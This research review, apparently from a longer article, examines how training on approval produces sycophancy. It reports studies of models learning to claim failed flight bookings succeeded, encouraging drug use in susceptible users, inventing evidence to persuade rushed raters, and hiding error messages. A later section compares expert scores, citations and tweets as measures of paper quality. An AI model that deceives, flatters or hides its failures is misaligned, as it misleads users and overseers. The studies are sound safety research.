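| Drops a correct answer when challenged | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
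| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Affirms the user when giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose 11.7 points during its last training stage, which rewarded checkable answers. This was the largest increase after the example-answer stage.

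Some of the scores had little room to rise. If p is the rate at which a model already sides with the user, p(1 − p) is 0.07 at 92%, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so even a real bias in the labels would have a small effect on a score that high. This limit doesn't explain the first test, where the scores were near the middle and preference training lowered two of the three.

A larger problem is that other language models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had also been through preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that human taste may have entered through these examples. They also found that, as measured by the models' internal activity, the preferred answers in all three models' preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Their results are good evidence that cleaning up preference labels won't eliminate sycophancy, but weaker evidence about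 what happens when a company gives heavy weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users.

### Training on thumbs alone

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme experiment, in which user approval was the only training signal. A language model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

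In one setting, a simulated user asked Llama to book a flight, and the booking system returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs down, so Llama learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement. Llama had been trained for safety and behaved well at the start, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

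Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the drug-use setting responsive to harmful encouragement. Llama learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behavior would barely change the average approval rate, and standard sycophancy tests often missed it. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped somewhat, but the remaining manipulation was sometimes subtler.

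The researchers designed these users to reward bad behavior and gave the susceptible ones descriptions that made them easy to spot, so the experiment can't show how often real users would teach a chatbot to lie. The flight booking is the most worrying part because even users with no unusual weakness may thank the chatbot for a ticket that doesn't exist if they can't see the error.

### Whether users can tell

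If people disliked flattery once they noticed it, their ratings would eventually correct the problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this with disputes between people. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers other members had judged to be at fault. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

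The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a dispute and an AI answer that either sided with the user or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

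Participants who had discussed their own conflict also rated themselves 25% more in the right than the comparison group did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. This is awkward for developers because users give higher ratings to the version that makes them less willing to make amends.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit is an imperfect human standard because its users tend to be argumentative, so ordinary people might flatter more than Reddit users do. They compared ChatGPT-5.5 with human advisors in live chats about how to split a possible £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisors.

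Participants rated ChatGPT as more inclined to agree with and reassure them, more trustworthy, and better at giving advice. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words and offered more facts, so flattery may not explain the higher ratings. But participants who saw more agreement from their advisor, human or AI, also tended to see that advisor as less manipulative. In its summary of the evidence, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes participants who rated sycophantic models as less biased.

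The advice had no detectable effect on how much people decided to donate. Average donations were £25.8 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. Sycophancy doesn't always change behavior, at least in a single short chat about a question with no right answer.

Advisors with a hidden aim had larger effects. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each consulted an AI advisor about three everyday decisions, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a fight with a friend. Every decision had one best option and three worse ones. A neutral advisor tried to help, a second had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of persuasion tactics.

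The journal PNAS published the final version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden instructions raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times. Adding the tactics did not reliably make the advisors more effective. Most participants called all three advisors helpful:

| Advisor | Purchases | Emotional problems |
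|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and persuasion tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

A developer could learn little from one "helpful" rating. If an advisor on purchases is equally likely to be neutral or to have a hidden aim without the tactics, the rating raises the chance that it is neutral from 50% to 53%. For emotional problems, the chance stays at 50%. The lack of a "helpful" rating was more informative, at least for purchases, where 2.5% of people did not call the neutral advisor helpful, compared with 13.2% for the one with a hidden aim. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But each group had only about 40 people, so those percentages represent roughly one person and five people.

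Sabour and colleagues reported that 28.9% of participants who got purchase advice from the advisor with persuasion tactics mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the advisors had access to participants' personality profiles. But like most people who press a thumbs-up button, the participants had no way to check which option was best.

Expertise may not solve this. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent that argued for one of two defensible methods, chosen by coin flip. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned it when explaining their choices. Since both methods were defensible, following the agent may have been reasonable. But people who don't notice an influence on their judgment can't correct for it when they rate the source.

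*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Users who expect it to tell them what they want to hear can discount the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less because its advice depends less on the facts. Similarly, if a friend praises every business plan, you can ignore the praise, but you still don't know whether yours is any good.

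### Agreement that users deserve

Training for approval is partly reasonable because the quality of many answers depends partly on taste. A model should also agree with users who are right, and simply subtracting reward for agreement would produce a model that disputes correct claims. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that applies only when the user's belief is false and is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. It also requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and subtle agreement, which developers don't yet have.

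Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to measure only unwarranted agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that called for correction or caution, and counted how often a model failed to challenge those claims. Their automatic grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else. Long impersonal text lowered it slightly.

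The models' training was the same with and without the profile, so better preference labels alone would not remove this source of sycophancy. The profile's effect also gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in some cases. Replacing human raters with LLM judges might not fix the problem either. When the same researchers trained a small model with judges that rewarded qualities such as empathy and social harmony, it agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than when they used judges that played those qualities down.

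## Raters with little time and the dispute over a model trained to convince them

ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button often can't check the answer, but raters who are given the source text can if they have time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters the source but only a few minutes, and compared how often they accepted wrong answers from the model before and after RLHF. Training made wrong answers much more convincing and barely changed how often the model was right. Other researchers then examined the code and found that, on one of the two tasks, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

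### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores that the same answer can receive:

- The *oracle reward* is what the developer really wants, which here means whether the answer is correct.
- The *human reward* is the verdict of a rater working under a time limit.
- The *training reward* is the automatic score that RLHF uses in place of the human reward, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

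If the training reward has the same weaknesses as the raters, the model can learn habits that raise both its reward and its ratings without making its answers more correct. The researchers call this "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). The name matters to the later dispute because it implies that the developer used ordinary methods and did nothing to encourage the behavior.

### The tasks and the raters

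One task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had determined which was correct. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

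The researchers trained the question-answering model, a version of Llama 2 7B, with two rewards. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions, and the general one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest official tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters and above the 0.49 between raters' verdicts and true correctness.

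The researchers screened their raters. For the questions, they hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, all experienced in Python and most of them students of computer science or electronic engineering.

Raters had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so raters could search it but not read it all. Raters judging programs could write tests and run them. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned from $1 for being wrong with full confidence to $9 for being right with full confidence.

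### More approval, no more accuracy

Raters reported how confident they were that each output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
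| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each comparison. Despite the small sample, the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Raters gave more wrong verdicts in all three cases. With the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. An equal rise in approval for right and wrong answers would not explain the increase if half the model's answers were right, because the additional correct verdicts would offset the additional wrong ones.

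Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline either. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible people.

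### How wrong answers persuaded

The model invented evidence before and after RLHF, but was better at it afterward. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model defended the wrong option with what looked like quotations from economic studies, with many figures in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

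Before training, the model's arguments often had obvious flaws. It sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it defended one option throughout, and any faulty reasoning was harder to spot. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which could fool even a rater who looked them up.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, and the trained model's wrong programs tended to pass those. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The version the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its tidy layout made the mistake easy to find.

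As a check, the researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards. On the reading questions, raters often found these models' explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to persuade.

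### A reward model that never received the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) object to the claim that the original paper's experiment used standard RLHF. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had earlier helped run the experiment in which Llama learned to lie about flight bookings to get a thumbs up.

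They found that the training code cut each passage of about 5,000 tokens to 482. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to identify the correct option, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the options and the model's argument, without any of the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

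In these conditions, a model can earn reward by guessing and then arguing well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even before any RLHF, the released model answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer inputs than Llama 2. They also asked the model to reason before answering. As the reward rose during training, accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

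A further run kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues treat the absence of a fall as a sign that the original result is fragile. That seems too strong, because the important original finding was that accuracy didn't improve, not that it fell from 52% to 50%. With the shortened passages, it still hardly improved.

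The re-examination reran only the questions with the general reward, partly because each run needed eight high-end chips for about three days. It also involved no human raters, so nobody knows whether the errors remaining in 28% of the corrected model's answers had become more convincing to people.

The objections to the programming result are weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics don't expect these flaws to account for most of the effect, but they didn't retrain that model.

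### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model, because real raters don't have time to check a long source against every answer and judges in earlier AI debate experiments hadn't received the whole passage either. They added that popular training software often cuts inputs short, that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

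They are right about real raters, but this doesn't justify the design. Their own raters had the passage and three minutes, whereas the reward model had no passage and no way to look anything up. The judges in the debate experiments had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations came from the passage. The article also described the method as "a standard RLHF pipeline". An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the trained model's inputs, so a reader couldn't have learned about the cuts from the table.

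The faults in the training code don't affect one of the experiment's two claims, that hurried raters accept many wrong answers. Before any RLHF, raters who had passed a trial, had the source and earned more for correct verdicts still accepted 30% of wrong programs and 41% to 47% of wrong answers to reading questions.

The reading questions don't support the other claim, that standard training makes this worse. They support the narrower claim that a model trained on a reward that can't detect errors learns to make its errors convincing, even to people who have the source. Developers should still worry about that, because a reward model may lack information in real training too. The programming result is better evidence for the broader claim, although passing two easy tests isn't the same as scoring well with a reward model built from preference labels.

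The false positive rate can also exaggerate the harm, because it ignores how often the model is wrong. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is

(1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

With the general reward in the original experiment, this share rose from about 22% (0.48 × 0.467) to 35% (0.50 × 0.702). If the corrected model's errors had become just as convincing, the share would have fallen from 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702). Users would have accepted fewer errors overall, even though each remaining error would have been harder to catch.

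Other evidence suggests that training for approval encourages misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, a marked increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and true but misleading statements. These changes in the model's writing don't show how often evaluators accepted false answers.

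### Raters who see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues' raters could have read every passage if they had been given an hour per question, but no amount of time helps a rater who can't see an error at all. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model in that situation.

In their analysis, a rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has to guess what sequence of events s lies behind it. The value the rater gives the observation is

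V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where G(s) is how good the events really were, B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives them after seeing o, and Σ means adding up over all the possibilities. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected G directly. It therefore favors behavior that looks good to the rater, whatever happened out of sight.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A successful installation is worth 6 points, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't learn that anything is broken. Installation succeeds half the time, and the log reports every success.

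If the log is empty, the agent either skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The agent's three options then compare as follows.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
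| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |

The last figure is the average of two values, 6 for a success and −0.6 for an empty log. Training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. Showing errors would look best to the rater only if they suspected a hidden failure behind more than five in six empty logs.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent's work looks better because the rater overestimates it by more than before. They also describe the opposite fault, *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work to prove that it did something. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting going over last week's work so thoroughly that no time remains to plan the next steps. The student makes less progress as a result, even though the supervisor is better informed.

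They prove that if RLHF settles on behavior that isn't truly the best, and the truly best behavior doesn't look best to the rater, then at least one of these faults must appear. The argument starts from an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The behavior that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best behavior, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, which means that overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. It also assumes, generously, that raters weigh the possibilities consistently.

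The analysis also applies to answers that are either right or wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and the rater is always certain, average overestimation is the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted. This share rose from 22% to 35% in the calculation above.

Developers could in principle correct for what raters can't see. In four small simulations of installation tasks, a version of RLHF that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behavior in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. To make this correction, developers must know what raters believe about events they didn't see, and even that isn't always enough. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so developers can't tell from the rater's choices how much the rater minds that difference.

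### Giving raters help

An AI assistant could save raters time or find things they would miss. Recent experiments suggest that its usefulness depends largely on whether it gives raters evidence or a verdict.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of help for crowd workers who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model, with or without material from an AI fact-checker. The most informative results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right about 60.5% of these, compared with 69.3% for raters working alone.

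Raters who saw the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its conclusions, were right 73.3% of the time. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and they did no worse than unaided raters on sentences it had misjudged. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly worse when it was wrong, so the overall gain disappeared. The raters had read warnings that the fact-checker could be mistaken.

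When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low, showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Helping reviewers find the relevant text also improved their accuracy in a legal setting. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gives citations to people checking whether debt cases meet legal requirements. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and reviews took 24% to 34% less time. The two accuracy figures imply a rise from about 88% to 94%, so the assistant removed nearly half of the errors.

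Written critiques are harder to judge because they mix evidence with opinion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier results in which CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Debate gives raters two opposing arguments instead of one verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate between two AI models and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Even so, judges who are wrong two times in five would produce poor labels. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from debate, but their debates had only one round and covered sentences on which the AI was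 unsure, so neither side may have had a strong case.

The largest recent test, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The study tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Claude Sonnet gave the rater three possible answers with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

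| Help | Accuracy on all items | When the AI was wrong, without help | When the AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | | |
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided into parts | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

These figures are for the most common answer among three raters. Raters with help corrected about two fifths fewer of the AI's errors but gained roughly as much on items that the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering alternatives didn't protect them, because when the AI's first choice was wrong and another listed option was right, they seldom picked the right one. On one set of items about deception, they did so only 11% of the time.

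Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the change. If it did, labels from assisted raters could be worse for training than their overall accuracy suggests, because the assistant's mistakes would become a bias that the raters share.

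## Scientific papers: expert recommendations, citations and tweets

People usually rate an AI answer once and rarely look at it again, whereas a scientific paper can be judged over a longer period. Experts review it before or soon after publication, other researchers may cite it for years, and the public may discuss it online. Researchers have compared these measures across tens of thousands of papers, so science is a good place to see whether these three groups value the same work.

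*Altmetrics* are counts of online attention to papers, such as tweets, blog mentions and saves in reference managers, which are programs for storing papers that a researcher plans to read or cite. The best-known reference manager is Mendeley, and a paper's Mendeley "readers" are the users who have saved it.

### F1000Prime's scores and tags

Much of this research uses expert scores from F1000Prime, a service launched in 2002 and later renamed Faculty Opinions. About 5,000 scientists and clinicians, nominated by their peers, recommend papers in biology and medicine, usually within a month of publication. They rate each paper good (1), very good (2) or exceptional (3) and explain their choice.

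F1000Prime has no score for a bad paper. According to *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (Bornmann, 2014), the company asked its experts about negative reviews, and they felt that these would damage a service meant to pick out the best research. An expert who thinks a recommended paper is flawed can publish a dissenting opinion.

The experts also tag papers. "New finding" marks original data, models or hypotheses, "technical advance" marks a new technique or a new use of an old one, and "confirmation" marks support for earlier results. "Good for teaching" marks key or especially well-written papers that students should know. The tags are separate from the score, so a paper rated only "good" can still be tagged as a technical advance. Unlike most preference labels, the tags give at least part of the rater's reason.

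### Citations and tweets form separate groups

Bornmann and Haunschild (2017), in *Do altmetrics correlate with the quality of papers?*, collected nine measures for 33,683 papers published between 2011 and 2013 that F1000Prime's experts had recommended. Four were citation counts, from two databases and over two periods. Two measured how often other papers cite the journal's recent articles. The other three were the numbers of Mendeley readers and tweets, and the Altmetric attention score, a weighted total of online mentions.

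Many of these measures rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them with principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of the measures. The first is the one that varies most from paper to paper, and each later one varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with those before it. The first component accounted for 72% of the variation and the second for 13%.

In the first component, the citation counts had weights of 0.41 to 0.46, Mendeley readers 0.40 and tweets 0.09. Tweets dominated the second component, with a weight of 0.73. The 72% partly reflects the choice of measures, since four of the nine are counts of citations to the same paper. The split between tweets and citations is more informative, as is the grouping of Mendeley readers with citations.

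Bornmann and Haunschild then used the components to predict each paper's total F1000Prime score, which is the sum of the scores from all the experts who recommended it. They repeated this with factor analysis, a related method, which put the journal measures in their own group. The table shows the increase in total score, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each group.

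| Group of measures | Principal components | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and readers | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Journal | part of the group above | 0.23 |
| Mainly tweets | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The regression behind these figures has the form

expected total score = exp(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a paper's value on one group of measures. In the factor analysis, b was 0.30 for citations and readers, so one standard deviation multiplied the expected score by e^0.30, or 1.35. The average total was about 2, so this is roughly 0.7 points. For tweets, b was 0.09, which gives an increase of 9%, or about 0.19 points.

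The contrast is less clear for the principal components, where b was 0.11 for citations and readers and 0.09 for tweets. The gap between 0.62 and 0.30 comes mostly from papers differing more on the first component than on the second. When the researchers checked their results with ordinary linear regression on logged values, the components' effects (0.13 and 0.09) were again closer together than the factors' effects (0.66 and 0.17).

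These results cover only biomedical papers that an expert had already recommended. They compare good papers with better ones, so they can't show whether citations or tweets would help identify bad ones. The total score also depends on how many experts noticed a paper, because three "good" scores add up to the same total as one "exceptional". A widely noticed paper could therefore have a higher score and more citations and tweets without being better.

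The analysis also takes expert opinion as the standard. Bornmann and Haunschild point out that people outside science write many of the tweets, and they recommend using tweet counts only for papers that already meet some standard of quality. Their recommendation is sensible if the aim is to measure scientific quality, but it doesn't settle what the tweets measure.

### What different readers respond to

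In *Validity of altmetrics data for measuring societal impact* (2014), Bornmann compared papers that had the same expert score but different tags. Among 13,678 papers published after 2011, those tagged "good for teaching" had about 38% more tweets. For a paper rated "very good" with no other tags, that was about seven extra tweets. The tags "new finding" and "technical advance" made no clear difference.

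The pattern was different for citations. In a separate set of 43,329 papers published before 2011, those tagged "new finding" had about 40% more citations, and those tagged "technical advance" had about 30% more. F1000Prime introduced the "good for teaching" tag only in 2011, so Bornmann couldn't test whether papers with it also had more citations.

Bornmann (2014), in *Usefulness of altmetrics for measuring the broader impact of research*, ran a smaller analysis of tweets, Facebook mentions and Mendeley readers for 1,082 papers from the open-access publisher PLOS. It adjusted for the journal as well as the expert score. Papers tagged "good for teaching" had about 2.2 times as many tweets and twice as many Facebook mentions, but no clear increase in Mendeley readers. Papers tagged "technical advance" had about 1.8 times as many Mendeley readers.

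These results make sense if people share papers they can understand and save papers they can use in their own research. Bornmann takes the tweets as a sign of interest outside science, but neither dataset records who wrote the tweets, and some may have come from lecturers.

Tweets also had some relation to the experts' scores. In the larger dataset, "exceptional" papers had on average about 5.3 times as many tweets as "good" ones, and 2.6 times as many citations. A few widely shared papers can strongly affect such averages, since 29% of the papers had no tweets and one had 2,161. Papers in prestigious journals may also receive both higher scores and more tweets. In the PLOS data, after adjustment for the journal, "exceptional" papers did not clearly have more tweets than "good" ones, though there were few "exceptional" papers to compare.

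### Novelty by formula and by expert tag

Researchers have also tried to measure novelty automatically, usually from the works a paper cites. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) checked three such measures against the experts' tags for 23,206 papers.

The most successful formula looks for unusual pairs of journals in a paper's reference list. For journals i and j, it calculates

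commonness = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

where N_ij is the number of times that papers cited the two journals together that year, N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. A commonness of 1 means that the two journals appear together about as often as chance would produce. The formula takes the commonness at the 10th percentile of the paper's pairs, so that its more unusual pairs determine the result, and then takes the negative logarithm. The average novelty score was 0.69, which corresponds to a commonness of 0.5.

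A second formula counts pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and gives more weight to pairs from distant fields. The third measures the share of a paper's keywords that are new to its field. The table shows how the number of tags changed when each score rose by one standard deviation.

| Tag | Unusual journal pairs | First-time journal pairs | New keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
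| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% | −12.2% |
| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% | −7.8% |
| Interesting hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% | −1.3% |
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% | −6.6% |
| Confirmation | −13.5% | −0.7% | −3.4% |

A valid measure of novelty should go up with the first four tags and down with the last. Only the first formula does this, and it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in any tag. Its best result may have a simpler explanation, because a paper on a drug target is likely to cite both pharmacology and basic biology journals whether or not its idea is new. The experts' tags are also an imperfect standard, since 70% of the papers had at least one "new finding" tag.

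### Grades from the UK's research assessment

The UK's national research assessments cover far more fields than F1000Prime. Panels of academics periodically grade work from the country's universities, and the results help to determine funding. In the 2014 round, called the Research Excellence Framework, the panels graded each paper from 0 to 4. Bornmann and Haunschild summarize an official comparison of those grades with altmetrics:

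| Measure | All fields | Strongest correlation | Weakest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendeley readers | 0.19 | 0.44 (clinical medicine) | −0.07 (philosophy) |
| Tweets | 0.07 | 0.23 (art and design) | −0.07 (music and performing arts) |

Citations tracked grades somewhat better. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.246 between grades and citations in the same official analysis. The correlation was 0.382 for papers from 2008 but only 0.154 for papers from 2013, which had had little time to be cited.

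The correlation also varied widely by field. Among papers from 2008, it was 0.68 in clinical medicine and about 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology. In almost all the social sciences, arts and humanities, it was below 0.3 or could have been chance. Someone who tested citations only on medical papers would greatly overestimate how well they match expert opinion elsewhere.

Even a fairly good correlation may be of little use for judging individual papers. Kousha and Thelwall looked at an attempt to predict from citations which of the 2008 papers had received the top grade. The predictions were right 76.4% of the time, while predicting that no paper had received the top grade would have been right 76.6% of the time.

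Citations could be related to the grade and still fail to improve on the simple rule. About 23% of the papers had the top grade, so predicting it for a group of papers improves on the rule only if more than half of that group has it. If highly cited papers were twice as likely as average to get the top grade, their chance would be about 47%, and predicting the top grade for them would still lower the accuracy.

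Grades and citations agreed much better when averaged over whole departments. In several fields, including chemistry and economics, the share of a department's papers with the top grade correlated above 0.8 with its share of highly cited papers. Many of the errors on single papers probably cancel out, as errors did when experts and crowd workers disagreed about chatbot answers but ranked the models in the same order.

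### How well experts agree about a paper

A weak correlation between expert scores and citations doesn't show which of the two measures quality poorly. One test of the experts is whether they agree with one another. In his analysis of F1000Prime's reliability, Bornmann found 14,476 papers with exactly two recommendations. The two experts gave the same score 51% of the time, and kappa was only 0.14, even though the second expert could see the first one's score. One reason may be that all the papers were good enough for somebody to recommend, so the experts had only fine distinctions to make.

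The reliability of a single score was 0.21, so the maximum correlation any measure could have with one expert's score is about √0.21, or 0.46. Bornmann pooled earlier results and found an average correlation of 0.246 between F1000Prime scores and citations, more than half of that rough maximum.

The decision to recommend a paper at all may be more informative than its score. By definition, 10% of all papers are in the most cited tenth for their field and year. Among F1000Prime's recommendations, the figure was 41% for papers scored "good", 57% for "very good" and 70% for "exceptional". Adjusting for the journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers) changed the figures to 48%, 55% and 60%. Recommendations might draw readers to a paper and so produce some of the citations.

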